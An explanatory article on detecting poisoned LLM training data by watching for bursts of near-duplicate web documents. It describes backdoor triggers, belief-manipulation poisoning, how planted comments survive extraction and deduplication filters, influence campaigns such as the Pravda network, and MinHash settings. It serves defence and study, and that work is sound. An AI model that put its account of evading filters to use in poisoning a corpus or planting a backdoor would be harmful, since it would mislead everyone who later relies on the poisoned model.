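# Detecting poisoned training data by monitoring for bursts of near-duplicate documents

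## How poisoned text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, called the training corpus. Most of this text comes from the open web. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will use it for training, to change how the finished model behaves. Anyone can start a website, edit Wikipedia or post a comment, and the software that gathers training text may collect what they write, so an attacker doesn't need to break into any system.

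Developers cannot read everything they collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and showed that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets by spending $60 on expired web domains. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found pages from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

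Nobody has time to read all the documents in a training set, but a developer can still count them. Mass publication should produce many similar documents within a short time, from sources that turn out to be connected. Catching a campaign this way depends on how much of that evidence remains when somebody looks, so it helps to follow one page from publication to training.

### From web page to training corpus

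Suppose that on 8 August 2026 someone publishes an article of invented praise for a brand of printer, hoping that future chatbots will recommend the brand. The page has an address and a host that serves it, and it probably shows a publication date, which the publisher can falsify.

The next step is a crawl, an automated pass over the web that saves copies of pages. According to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl's crawl for that month ran from 7 to 20 August and saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows an example of the raw record saved for a page. It contains the time of capture to the second, the page's address, the server's IP address and response headers, the complete HTML, and a hash, a short code computed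 from the content so that identical content yields an identical code. If no earlier crawl holds the document, the capture time is its first-seen date. That date may be weeks later than publication, but the publisher cannot backdate it.

Common Crawl publishes each whole crawl as a snapshot that does not change. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but Carlini and colleagues worked out that an edit made just before a snapshot stays in the snapshot after editors remove it from the site.

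Models train on text, so extraction software then strips out the HTML and menus. Common Crawl also supplies plain-text files, which keep each page's web address and capture time but drop the server's IP address, the headers and the page's links. The text often also loses the boundary between what a site's owner wrote and what visitors added underneath. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attacker could exploit this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with short texts of their own, then ran the pages through the tools behind Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish their data pipeline. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

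Filtering and deduplication follow, and they remove most of what the crawlers saved. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the counts:

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English-language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
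| Final web pool | 9.7 billion |
| Web pages in the training mix | 3.15 billion |

The filters drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are very short or very long, are not in English, or are full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A classifier later scores the remaining pages for quality. These steps target low-quality text, so they are not designed to catch a fluent paragraph about printers. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues brought to this stage, 5.5% passed every filter with the planted text inside, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. They did not consider the difference significant.

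Multiplying the stages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. This makes the attack look harder than it is, because 0.034 is the share of pages that have comments at all. By the same numbers, an attacker who tried only those pages would succeed about once in 25 attempts. The rate would be lower if the sites' spam controls blocked some attempts, which the experiment did not test on live sites.

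Deduplication destroys the most evidence. Developers remove all but one of each set of copies, including near-duplicates, which share most of their text without being identical. The Olmo 3 pipeline groups similar documents into clusters and keeps only the one with the latest crawl date from each cluster. It first divides the corpus into 32 slices and deduplicates each separately, so if the printer article had appeared on 300 sites with trivial changes, at most 32 copies would remain. An investigator would lose the other copies' addresses, the total number of copies and probably the earliest date, all of which would be useful. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that the counts are lost, but mentions it because earlier research had found that heavily duplicated pages tend to be of slightly higher quality.

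Deduplication weakens a crude poisoning campaign, but Graf and colleagues found that adding a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because pages that share a comment of about 37 words still differ in the rest of their text. The Olmo 3 pipeline also removes repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, roughly twice the length of such a comment.

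Developers could keep each text's history when they remove duplicates. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) reduced 786 million web texts from 26 crawls of German academic sites to 111 million unique ones, and recorded the addresses, capture times, frequency and crawls for each. They did nearly all the processing on one large computer. However, their collection is about a fiftieth of the size of Olmo 3's at the same stage, and they merged only exact copies, so it remains uncertain how much computing this would take for near-duplicates across the whole web.

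Language models are usually trained on text without metadata. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an exception, in which each document includes its domain name for the first 90% of training but not the last 10%. Ordinary training text doesn't show whether an article has a twenty-year history or is one of 300 copies that appeared last August.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

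One of poisoners' two main aims is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments from which models build text. About 250 such documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise.

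Belief manipulation works without a trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour a claim, brand or narrative in ordinary use, so the effect reaches everyone who asks about the subject. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson, and others that contained false claims. One of their models, trained on data that was 0.1% poison, answered that Texas is smaller than California.

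### Why inspect the data before training

Both kinds of poison are hard to deal with afterwards. Testing will rarely expose a backdoor, because the poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish their gibberish-producing models from clean ones on ordinary prompts. The later training that turns a raw model into a helpful chatbot does not reliably remove poison either. Three of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested still had measurable effects after this training; the exception was a backdoor meant to switch off the model's safety training.

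Methods for removing backdoors typically require the trigger, a clean model for comparison or a lot of computing, according to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, further training on clean text left the backdoors working, but that run was short, about 84 million tokens by the reported settings, and more clean text might do more. The paper's main result is that training a model to ignore one known trigger sometimes disabled other triggers too. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived such treatment, and a defender who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot know which kind it is.

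Belief manipulation may fade more easily. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, again at 0.1% of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the effect persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Neither study covers models of the size most people now use.

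If removal fails, the remaining option is to retrain the model from scratch on cleaner data. Checking the corpus before training avoids that expense. Anthropic points out that it also gives the defender an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. The attacker cannot revise the text once it is in a snapshot, and the defender can re-examine it later with better tools.

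Judging documents one at a time would not be enough, even with the staff to do it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to teach a backdoor on its own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A developer who trained a test model on a suspicious batch alone and saw nothing odd could therefore not conclude that the batch was safe. Their experiments concern fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, so the result may not carry over to a web corpus. It is still a reason to look for a warning sign that does not depend on predicting what a given document will teach.

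### Poisoned search results are a different problem

Many chatbots search the web while they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the results into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that text. Someone who gets a false page into the results can change the answer immediately. *AI Manipulation*, a web page about research by the think tank Demos, states that this technique works on the live web and does not change the model.

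Press reports often don't distinguish between poisoned search results and poisoned training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that set out to "poison" language models, but its leading example is an AI summary of DuckDuckGo search results that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is evidence about search and doesn't show whether the claim entered any training corpus. The chatbots in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) cited their source, which also suggests search. Audits of chatbot answers tend to measure both routes at once. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises an audit that gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. In that audit, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. These figures don't show whether the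 repeated claims came from search or training. DFRLab attributes the earlier findings about Russian propaganda to retrieval, and looked in Common Crawl for evidence about training. A page in Common Crawl must still pass most of the filters before it enters a training corpus.

The remedies differ too. If a search provider demotes or drops a site, answers that depended on it should change. Text that a model has already been trained on keeps its influence after the site is gone. Asking the same question with web search switched off is a fair first test of where a false claim came from, since a claim that still appears cannot have come from a live search.

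### What a campaign leaves behind

Anyone who tries to poison a corpus through the open web has to publish documents, and a developer can record how many appear, when, and where they come from. The developer can then compare these records with normal arrivals. The baseline for this comparison is the number of new documents expected in a given period if nothing unusual is happening. A burst is a period in which far more documents from one cluster of near-duplicates arrive than the baseline.

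Take the printer article again. Suppose that crawls over the past year turned up two or three new pages a month resembling it, and that the August crawl turns up 300, spread over 60 domains. Three questions arise, and each needs its own evidence:

- Are the documents similar? Only a comparison of the texts can settle this.
- Did they arrive abnormally? That takes first-seen dates and a baseline.
- Do they share an origin? Here the evidence is provenance: the domain, host, author account and history behind each document.

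Near-duplicate text, a burst of publication or a shared host proves little on its own. Copies of a software licence are similar wherever they appear, a product launch sets off a burst of articles, and one hosting company may serve many unrelated sites. A developer who acted on any one of these signs would be overwhelmed by false alarms, which are harmless clusters that the monitor flags. A cluster that shows all three deserves a person's attention, although a press release that a printer company posted on 60 of its own sites would show them too.

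Developers can still compare documents for similarity quite late in the pipeline, but dates and origins are lost earlier, so they have to run the monitor before deduplication or keep the kind of history that Idahl and colleagues kept. Planted comments are harder to date and trace, because they may be the only new lines at the end of a ten-year-old page with a respectable owner. To address this, Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive snapshots of the same page and treating it as riskier when visitors have added text between them.

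## What mass-publishing campaigns look like on record

The printer campaign was hypothetical, but researchers and journalists have counted the output of several real ones. Few match the expected pattern of many near-duplicates arriving at once from connected sites, and the largest barely looks like a burst.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically copy and translate pro-Kremlin material, much of it from Russian news agencies and Telegram channels. Viginum, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the network in February 2024. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) uses technical traces to connect it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

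The best-known estimate of the network's output comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US non-profit knew of 182 domains and subdomains, but many only redirect to others, leaving 97 distinct sites. In January and February 2025, its researchers picked ten sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the site aimed at Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, with a mean of 213.4. Scaling the mean up to the whole network, they estimated 20,273 articles per 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

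The estimate of 20,273 articles is slightly off, since it matches the mean rate for 95 sites, and 97 sites would publish about 20,700. Sampling error affects the estimate far more. The Serbian-language site supplied over half the articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would drop to about 11,000. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. For this reason the American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low.

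Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. Sensika's *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* covers 643,601 articles aimed at 45 countries over three months ending in March 2025, roughly 7,000 a day. The American Sunlight Project's estimate for the whole network works out at about 10,000 a day. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) gives 6.3 million articles for 2025, about 17,000 a day, on nearly 300 active sites. These totals are hard to reconcile with *Link by link* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which attributes about 6 million articles since 2014 to roughly 90 sites. The organisations probably define the network differently.

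The American Sunlight Project's estimate works out to about 105 articles per site per day across 97 sites. The distribution is very uneven, and half of the sampled sites published 14 or fewer a day. A busy news site could easily publish a hundred, so hardly any of these sites would stand out by volume alone. The total is unusual, but a developer can compute it only after working out that the sites belong together.

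DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* describes articles that CheckFirst, a Finnish company, collected through the interface that the network's sites use to load their own content. The articles appeared steadily around the clock, which suggests that publishing is mostly automated. Individual country sites also had surges. The French site published unusually heavily on 27 February 2024, amid discussion of sending French troops to Ukraine, and again on 25 August, after French police arrested the head of Telegram. Honest newspapers also publish more on such days, so these surges would be weak evidence of a campaign.

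The clearest jumps come when new sites open. DFRLab found 21 new domains aimed at Ukrainian cities on 3 August 2024, all at one IP address. On 8 November, three days after the US presidential election, subdomains named after Trump, Macron, the EU and NATO all appeared within three hours. Another 28 subdomains followed between 3 December and 8 January. A monitor could catch these openings, but one that compared each month with the recent past would have nothing to flag after a few months, because the high volume would have become part of the baseline.

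Sites on subdomains are harder to date because public registration records give a creation date only for the parent domain. The American Sunlight Project points out that anyone tracing the network's growth therefore needs web archives or continuous observation. A crawler's first-seen dates would work.

### Copies and translations

The network fits the pattern better on similarity, because it publishes almost nothing original. Many of its sites offer an English version, and the American Sunlight Project found that the sites aimed at North Korea and Syria displayed identical English articles at different addresses. A near-duplicate test would easily group these articles.

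The network also publishes stories in translation, which makes the copies harder to match. On 3 February 2026, twenty of its sites carried a story about a phone call in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy supposedly described the front as catastrophic. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) traces the story to the website of a Belgian entertainment radio station and lists versions in eleven languages. In September 2026, DFRLab documented a fake Politico story about Armenian tomatoes that reached eighteen languages in 29 hours. A program that compares wording would find almost nothing in common between a Greek article and its Dutch translation. To recognize them as versions of one story, a developer would have to compare meaning or translate everything first.

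Copying also makes it harder to tell which documents in a cluster belong to the campaign. By April 2025 the network had published 3.7 million articles. DFRLab counted 136,000 of them that named the Russian state news agency TASS as a source and 54,000 that named the state broadcaster RT. Any cluster built around such an article may include the original and copies on sites outside the network. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found identical or nearly identical copies of RT's articles at 3,019 addresses on 316 domains. A large cluster is therefore evidence that a text has spread widely, but it doesn't identify who spread it.

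The American Sunlight Project infers that the network is aimed at language models because its sites serve human readers poorly, with no search function, bad formatting and unreliable scrolling. It also allows that the operators may want to saturate the web, or to make a claim feel familiar by repeating it in many places. DFRLab traces the first sites to around 2014, which complicates the inference because the operators were already mass-copying content years before there were language-model chatbots to influence. They may since have found a new use for the method, and the copies can enter a training corpus whatever the operators intended.

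### What reached Common Crawl

A developer sees only the pages that a crawler saves, and at first Common Crawl saved very few of the network's pages. DFRLab's April 2026 audit found that the archive held 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap, which lists its pages for crawlers, grew much faster over the same period. The site had already published 257,800 articles by April 2025, so even the later figure is less than a sixth of its output.

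The thousandfold rise in the archive reflects a change in crawling more than a change in publishing. The English site had been adding articles since 2023, and DFRLab thinks the crawler visited more often because its rating of the domain had risen. Redirects and outside links may also have contributed. In the autumn of 2024 the operators redirected many of their older domains to the one that hosts the English site, and ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025.

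A monitor that relied on first-seen dates would have registered a burst even though the site was publishing continuously. The alarm would have been useful in this case, though for the wrong reason, and an old cookery forum that a crawler had just discovered would also set it off. Before concluding that documents were published suddenly because they appeared suddenly in the crawl, a developer needs to know whether the crawler had visited the site before and how much of it the crawler used to save.

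Spread over a year, 40,000 pages come to about 3,300 a month, or roughly one for every 200,000 new addresses in the August 2026 crawl. That is too few to show up in the total number of new documents, so the monitor has to count within clusters or groups of related domains.

To find out whether such text gets as far as a model, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has not had the further training that produces a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A close match is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. They could not use this method on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. They tested material from older operations instead:

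- An RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine came back almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- Reliable Recent News (RRN), a site connected with the Russian operation Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive from 2023. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of its text.
- Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, also yielded nothing in tests of its ordinary pages. These pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the copies that the researchers checked contained no article text.
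- Press releases on Glassbridge sites do not depend on JavaScript. The model reproduced one of them, about a Chinese television documentary on the Iraq War, almost verbatim.

The RT result is the strongest of these, and it suggests that repeated copies of one text affect a model more than a large number of different pages. A page's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model trains on it, but the RRN result is weaker evidence of this than DFRLab suggests, because models also fail to reproduce much of the text they do train on, especially text that appears only once or twice in the training data. The press release's publisher also sent it out through PR Newswire, a commercial service, so the model may have learned it from a copy unrelated to Glassbridge.

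DFRLab notes that Meta filters and deduplicates its data before training, and that no completion test can reconstruct a training corpus exactly. It also notes that the tested model is about two generations behind the leading ones, and was chosen because companies rarely release large models in this raw form. Given these caveats, the audit's claim that propaganda has already compromised training data is fair for the RT article, but for the Pravda network the audit shows only that the pages are in the archive.

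### Campaigns that arrive all at once

The best recorded example of a true burst is the website of the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", which presents itself as a think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm, Piro, produces the site and that the Israeli government pays for it. The Guardian counted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, published on the site between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to Cakirtekin (2026), *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots*. The site published 73 of them on 12 and 13 August, or more than 36 a day, compared with about 7 a day for the rest of the period. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* also reports at least 100 articles in just over a week.

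The timing of these reports is more striking than their similarity. They average about 4,500 words and answer different questions, so a test for near-duplicates would probably leave most of them ungrouped. Still, almost every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, and according to Cakirtekin, mentions of genocide or apartheid repeatedly come with a reminder that no court has made a final ruling. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) also describes recurring phrases and a single study that the site cites 454 times, nearly four times per report on average. Shared citations might therefore reveal more about such a site than shared wording.

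The printed dates are also misleading. Copies of the reports are on public file because a US law requires disclosure of Piro's work for a foreign government. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated 25 June, and its *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026) is dated 7 July. Both are also marked "updated August 6, 2026", the day the site began publishing. The writers may have finished drafts in June and July, but a monitor that sorted documents by their printed dates would still spread part of the burst over the preceding weeks.

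First-seen dates have a different weakness here. Common Crawl's August crawl began a day after the site launched and continued after the burst ended, so it could have captured all 124 reports. The capture times would then reflect the crawler's route through the site rather than the order of publication, and the two-day peak would disappear. The crawl would still show a domain with no history and more than a hundred long documents, but so would a crawl of an honest institute that had just moved its archive to a new address.

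It is also unclear whether training data was the target. 404 Media describes the site as an attempt to influence chatbots that search the web. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Guardian that the more significant aim may be to influence training data, because chatbots give no source for readers to check when they repeat something learned in training. An earlier project for Israel left even less to detect, since its nine websites with carefully chosen content need not produce any burst. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the sites' makers built an imitation AI platform to test which pages it would pick up.

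### Two Russian sites with different beginnings

The websites WarOnFakes and RRN launched within a week of each other in March 2022. Both published pro-Kremlin articles in several languages, and they covered many of the same subjects. For *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites*, Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023) collected a year of posts from each site, which came to 14,053 language versions of 3,447 articles.

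WarOnFakes, which imitates a fact-checking site, published 60 posts on its first day and averaged 34 a day during its first week. The week's total was about 240, more than three and a half times its usual 66. RRN published 7 posts on its first day and averaged 21 a day in its first week, for a total of about 150, which was below the 200 or so a week it later settled at. A rule based on an unusually heavy first week would have caught WarOnFakes but missed RRN.

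The first-week counts for WarOnFakes may be too high if they rely on the dates printed on posts, because they could include translations that the operators added later and backdated. Both sites used WordPress, publishing software that lets an author give a post any date but numbers posts in the order they were created. Heppell and colleagues used these numbers to find that the operators had backdated 39.4% of the Arabic posts, and had dated two translations of one English article 136 days too early. The operators apparently wanted the translations to look as timely as the originals.

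The two sites had only 25 identical articles in common, mostly from March 2022, and published them at different times. But when Heppell and colleagues sorted sentences from the English articles into 144 topics, 126 of the topics appeared on both sites, so the sites told much the same story in different words. They also published on a different schedule from the Pravda network. Fewer than a tenth of the posts had weekend dates, and both sites published least during the Russian New Year holidays. People seem to have been doing the work, which doesn't make the campaign any easier to detect than a faster, automated one.

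### Bursts of websites, and volunteers

Sometimes the burst is in website registrations rather than articles. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that uses language models to rewrite news stories, registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May 2024, according to the security company Recorded Future (2024). The network takes articles from mainstream, conservative and Russian state media and publishes altered versions within 24 hours. Registration dates would reveal the preparations before most of the articles existed. Once published, each story would appear among dozens of legitimate reports of the same event. Spikes in publication would not be enough to identify the campaign, since networks of partisan local-news sites also publish in spikes.

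Volunteers have also tried to poison models. Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in 2026, gives website owners deliberately faulty material to serve to AI crawlers, and a Reddit group has similar aims. Both are loosely coordinated, and their content varies. Participants may not use the same text, host or timetable, so there may be no cluster to find. Developers would have the best chance of detecting material that many site owners take from one source, provided that some of it repeats.

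### Whether any of this changed a model

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Outlets including Axios covered the audit (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025), and many people took it as proof that the campaign was working.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Of the 416 answers in their own audit, which UTS summarised, 21 supported disinformation and 34 referred to the network's sites, but only four of those 34 used the sites to support a false claim.

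Alyukov and colleagues attribute the 34 references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All or nearly all of the references came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. They argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites would have come up across all kinds of questions. This explanation is reasonable for chatbots that search the web, since a search for an obscure false claim will mostly return pages published by the people who made it up.

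This evidence is less decisive about training. If a model had learned a false story from a few hundred copies, the story would also show up mainly when somebody asked about it. By the paper's percentages, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, but almost all the references to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. The source of Gemini's errors remains unexplained.

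The evidence that search was responsible is better in Copilot's case. The Decoder, reporting on a later NewsGuard audit, noted that Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. We would expect this change if Microsoft had blocked some sites and the search then found the same material elsewhere.

Newer audits have not resolved the question. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, but the claims concerned the news in general. In late April, Marchl and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude, which can search the web, on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Claude repeated them in 3 of 20 answers to prompts written in the voice of ordinary users. It cited Russian state-affiliated media each time, which again suggests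 that the claims came from search. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

A comparison over time gives little support to the idea that volume alone makes chatbots repeat disinformation. The American Sunlight Project cites a NewsGuard audit from June 2024 in which ten chatbots reproduced Russian disinformation 31.8% of the time. The network then had 59 known domains and subdomains. By February 2025 it had 182, and a month later NewsGuard's figure was 33%. The comparison is rough because the audits tested different claims and the chatbots changed in the meantime.

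The quantities also make a broad effect on training unlikely so far. The 40,000 English pages would be about 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion, before any filtering. Experiments on belief manipulation have typically used 0.1%, about fifty times as much. The effect could be larger on a narrow subject, such as a supposed laboratory in Armenia, where a few hundred pages may be most of the material on the web. The network's claims can also enter training data indirectly, through sites that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles in several languages, and ISD judged that 81% of the English-language pages it reviewed treated the network as a credible source. A claim that enters a corpus through a newspaper or an encyclopedia no longer resembles the original text and comes from a respectable domain.

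There is good evidence that a model can memorise a piece of state propaganda, and that chatbots sometimes retrieve the Pravda network's pages. No evidence yet shows that the network has changed the answers any model gives from its training alone. Running DFRLab's completion test on a large model with more recent training data would help, as would asking a set of narrow questions with web search switched off.

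The campaigns compare as follows. The figures for WarOnFakes and RRN count each language version separately.

| Campaign | Volume | Timing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 10,000 articles a day on 97 sites (early 2025) | Continuous, with jumps when sites open and surges around major news | Copies and translations of existing material |
| Hanover Institute | 124 reports on one site | Nine days, with 73 reports in two of them | Different texts with shared phrases and citations |
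| WarOnFakes | 3,542 posts in a year | First week over three times the usual rate | Shared format; 25 articles identical to RRN's |
| RRN | 10,511 posts in a year | Slow start, then about 200 a week | Same topics as WarOnFakes, mostly in different words |
| CopyCop | 120 new websites | Registered within three days | Rewritten versions of real news articles |

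## Finding near-duplicates among billions of documents

To count the pages in a campaign, a developer first needs a program to work out which pages belong together. Engineers already do most of this work when they deduplicate a corpus, and a monitor could use the same methods. It would need different settings, though, because the usual ones miss almost every pair of pages that share only half their text.

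### Why a program cannot compare every pair

Exact copies are easy to find by computing a hash of each document's text and sorting the hashes, which puts identical ones next to each other. But adding one comma to a page changes its hash completely, so 300 slightly varied printer articles would have 300 unrelated hashes.

Comparing every document with every other would take too long. A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 8 × 10¹⁹ for the 12.8 billion documents that remain after the *Olmo 3* pipeline removes exact copies. At a billion comparisons a second, this would take some 2,600 years. Checking only the 0.7 billion new addresses from the August 2026 crawl against that collection would still take nearly 300 years.

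The standard method skips almost all of these comparisons. The makers of models including GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 used it, according to *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024).

### Measuring how much two texts overlap

The program first cuts each document into overlapping sequences of words, often called shingles or n-grams. Take two sentences that differ in one word, cut into sequences of three:

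- A: this printer never jams and always prints on time
- B: this printer rarely jams and always prints on time

Each nine-word sentence has seven three-word sequences. Three contain the changed word, and the other four appear in both sentences: "jams and always", "and always prints", "always prints on" and "prints on time".

Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that two documents share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

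J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Sentences A and B share four sequences, and each has three that the other lacks. That makes ten distinct sequences, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0.

Changing one of the nine words lowered the similarity by more than half, because each word belongs to several sequences. Web pipelines usually use five-word sequences, which makes the measure even stricter. A 500-word article has 496 of these sequences. If no two changed words fall in the same sequence, changing 14 words lowers the article's similarity to the original to 0.75, and changing 33 lowers it to 0.5. A reader would probably still consider both edited versions the same article as the original.

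Similarity scores also depend on the unit of text being compared, so 0.8 in one pipeline is not equivalent to 0.8 in a pipeline that uses a different unit. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that uses sequences of five characters instead of five words. Changing a word then affects a smaller share of the sequences, but unrelated texts in the same language also have more sequences in common.

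### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Storing and comparing hundreds of sequences per document would be slow. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in the late 1990s, replaces them with a short list of numbers called the document's signature. To compute each number on the list, the program uses a different hash function to turn every sequence in the document into an effectively random number, then keeps only the smallest.

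The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, J. In the printer example, each of the ten different sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number. Four of the ten are in both sentences, and if one of these gets the smallest number, both sentences keep that number. So the sentences agree on about 40% of hash functions, and the share of matching numbers in two signatures is an estimate of J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k) for k hash functions. With 112 functions and a true similarity of 0.5, that is about 0.05.

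Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still too many pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by dividing each signature into bands. The program puts two documents in the same bucket if they agree on every number in at least one band, and only documents that share a bucket count as possible duplicates. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe settings that many later projects have copied: sequences of five words and 112 hash functions, in 14 bands of 8. For two documents with similarity s, and b bands of r hashes each, the chance of a match follows in four steps:

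- They agree on any one hash with probability s.
- They agree on a whole band with probability s^r.
- They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 14 bands of 8, the method catches 92% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and 77% at 0.75, but only 5% at 0.5. More hashes make the transition steeper. The corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used 9,000 hashes per document, in 450 bands of 20, which Penedo and colleagues decided was not worth the extra computing and storage. This table applies the formula to four projects' settings:

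| Bands × hashes | Used in | Similarity 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 8 | Penedo and colleagues | 0.2% | 5% | 77% | 92% |
| 26 × 11 | *Olmo 3* | 0.01% | 1% | 67% | 90% |
| 450 × 20 | *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | almost 0 | 0.04% | 76% | 99.5% |
| 16 × 4 | *SomaliWeb v1* | 18% | 64% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The program then joins the matches into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three usually go into one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. Long chains of matches can produce huge clusters of loosely related pages, so many pipelines check the matches afterwards. The Olmo 3 pipeline computes the exact similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents. For larger clusters, it repeats the hashing with 200 bands of 31 hashes. With these settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have only an 18% chance of matching,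 so a very large campaign with moderate variation between its pages might break up into smaller clusters.

### What happens to a half-rewritten text

Suppose the printer campaign's author keeps 250 words of a 500-word article in one block and rewrites the other 250. The two versions share about 246 of their 746 distinct sequences, so their similarity is only 0.33 even though half the words are the same. FineWeb's settings would catch about one such pair in 500. The similarity would be 0.5 if the author kept the whole article and added an equal amount of new text.

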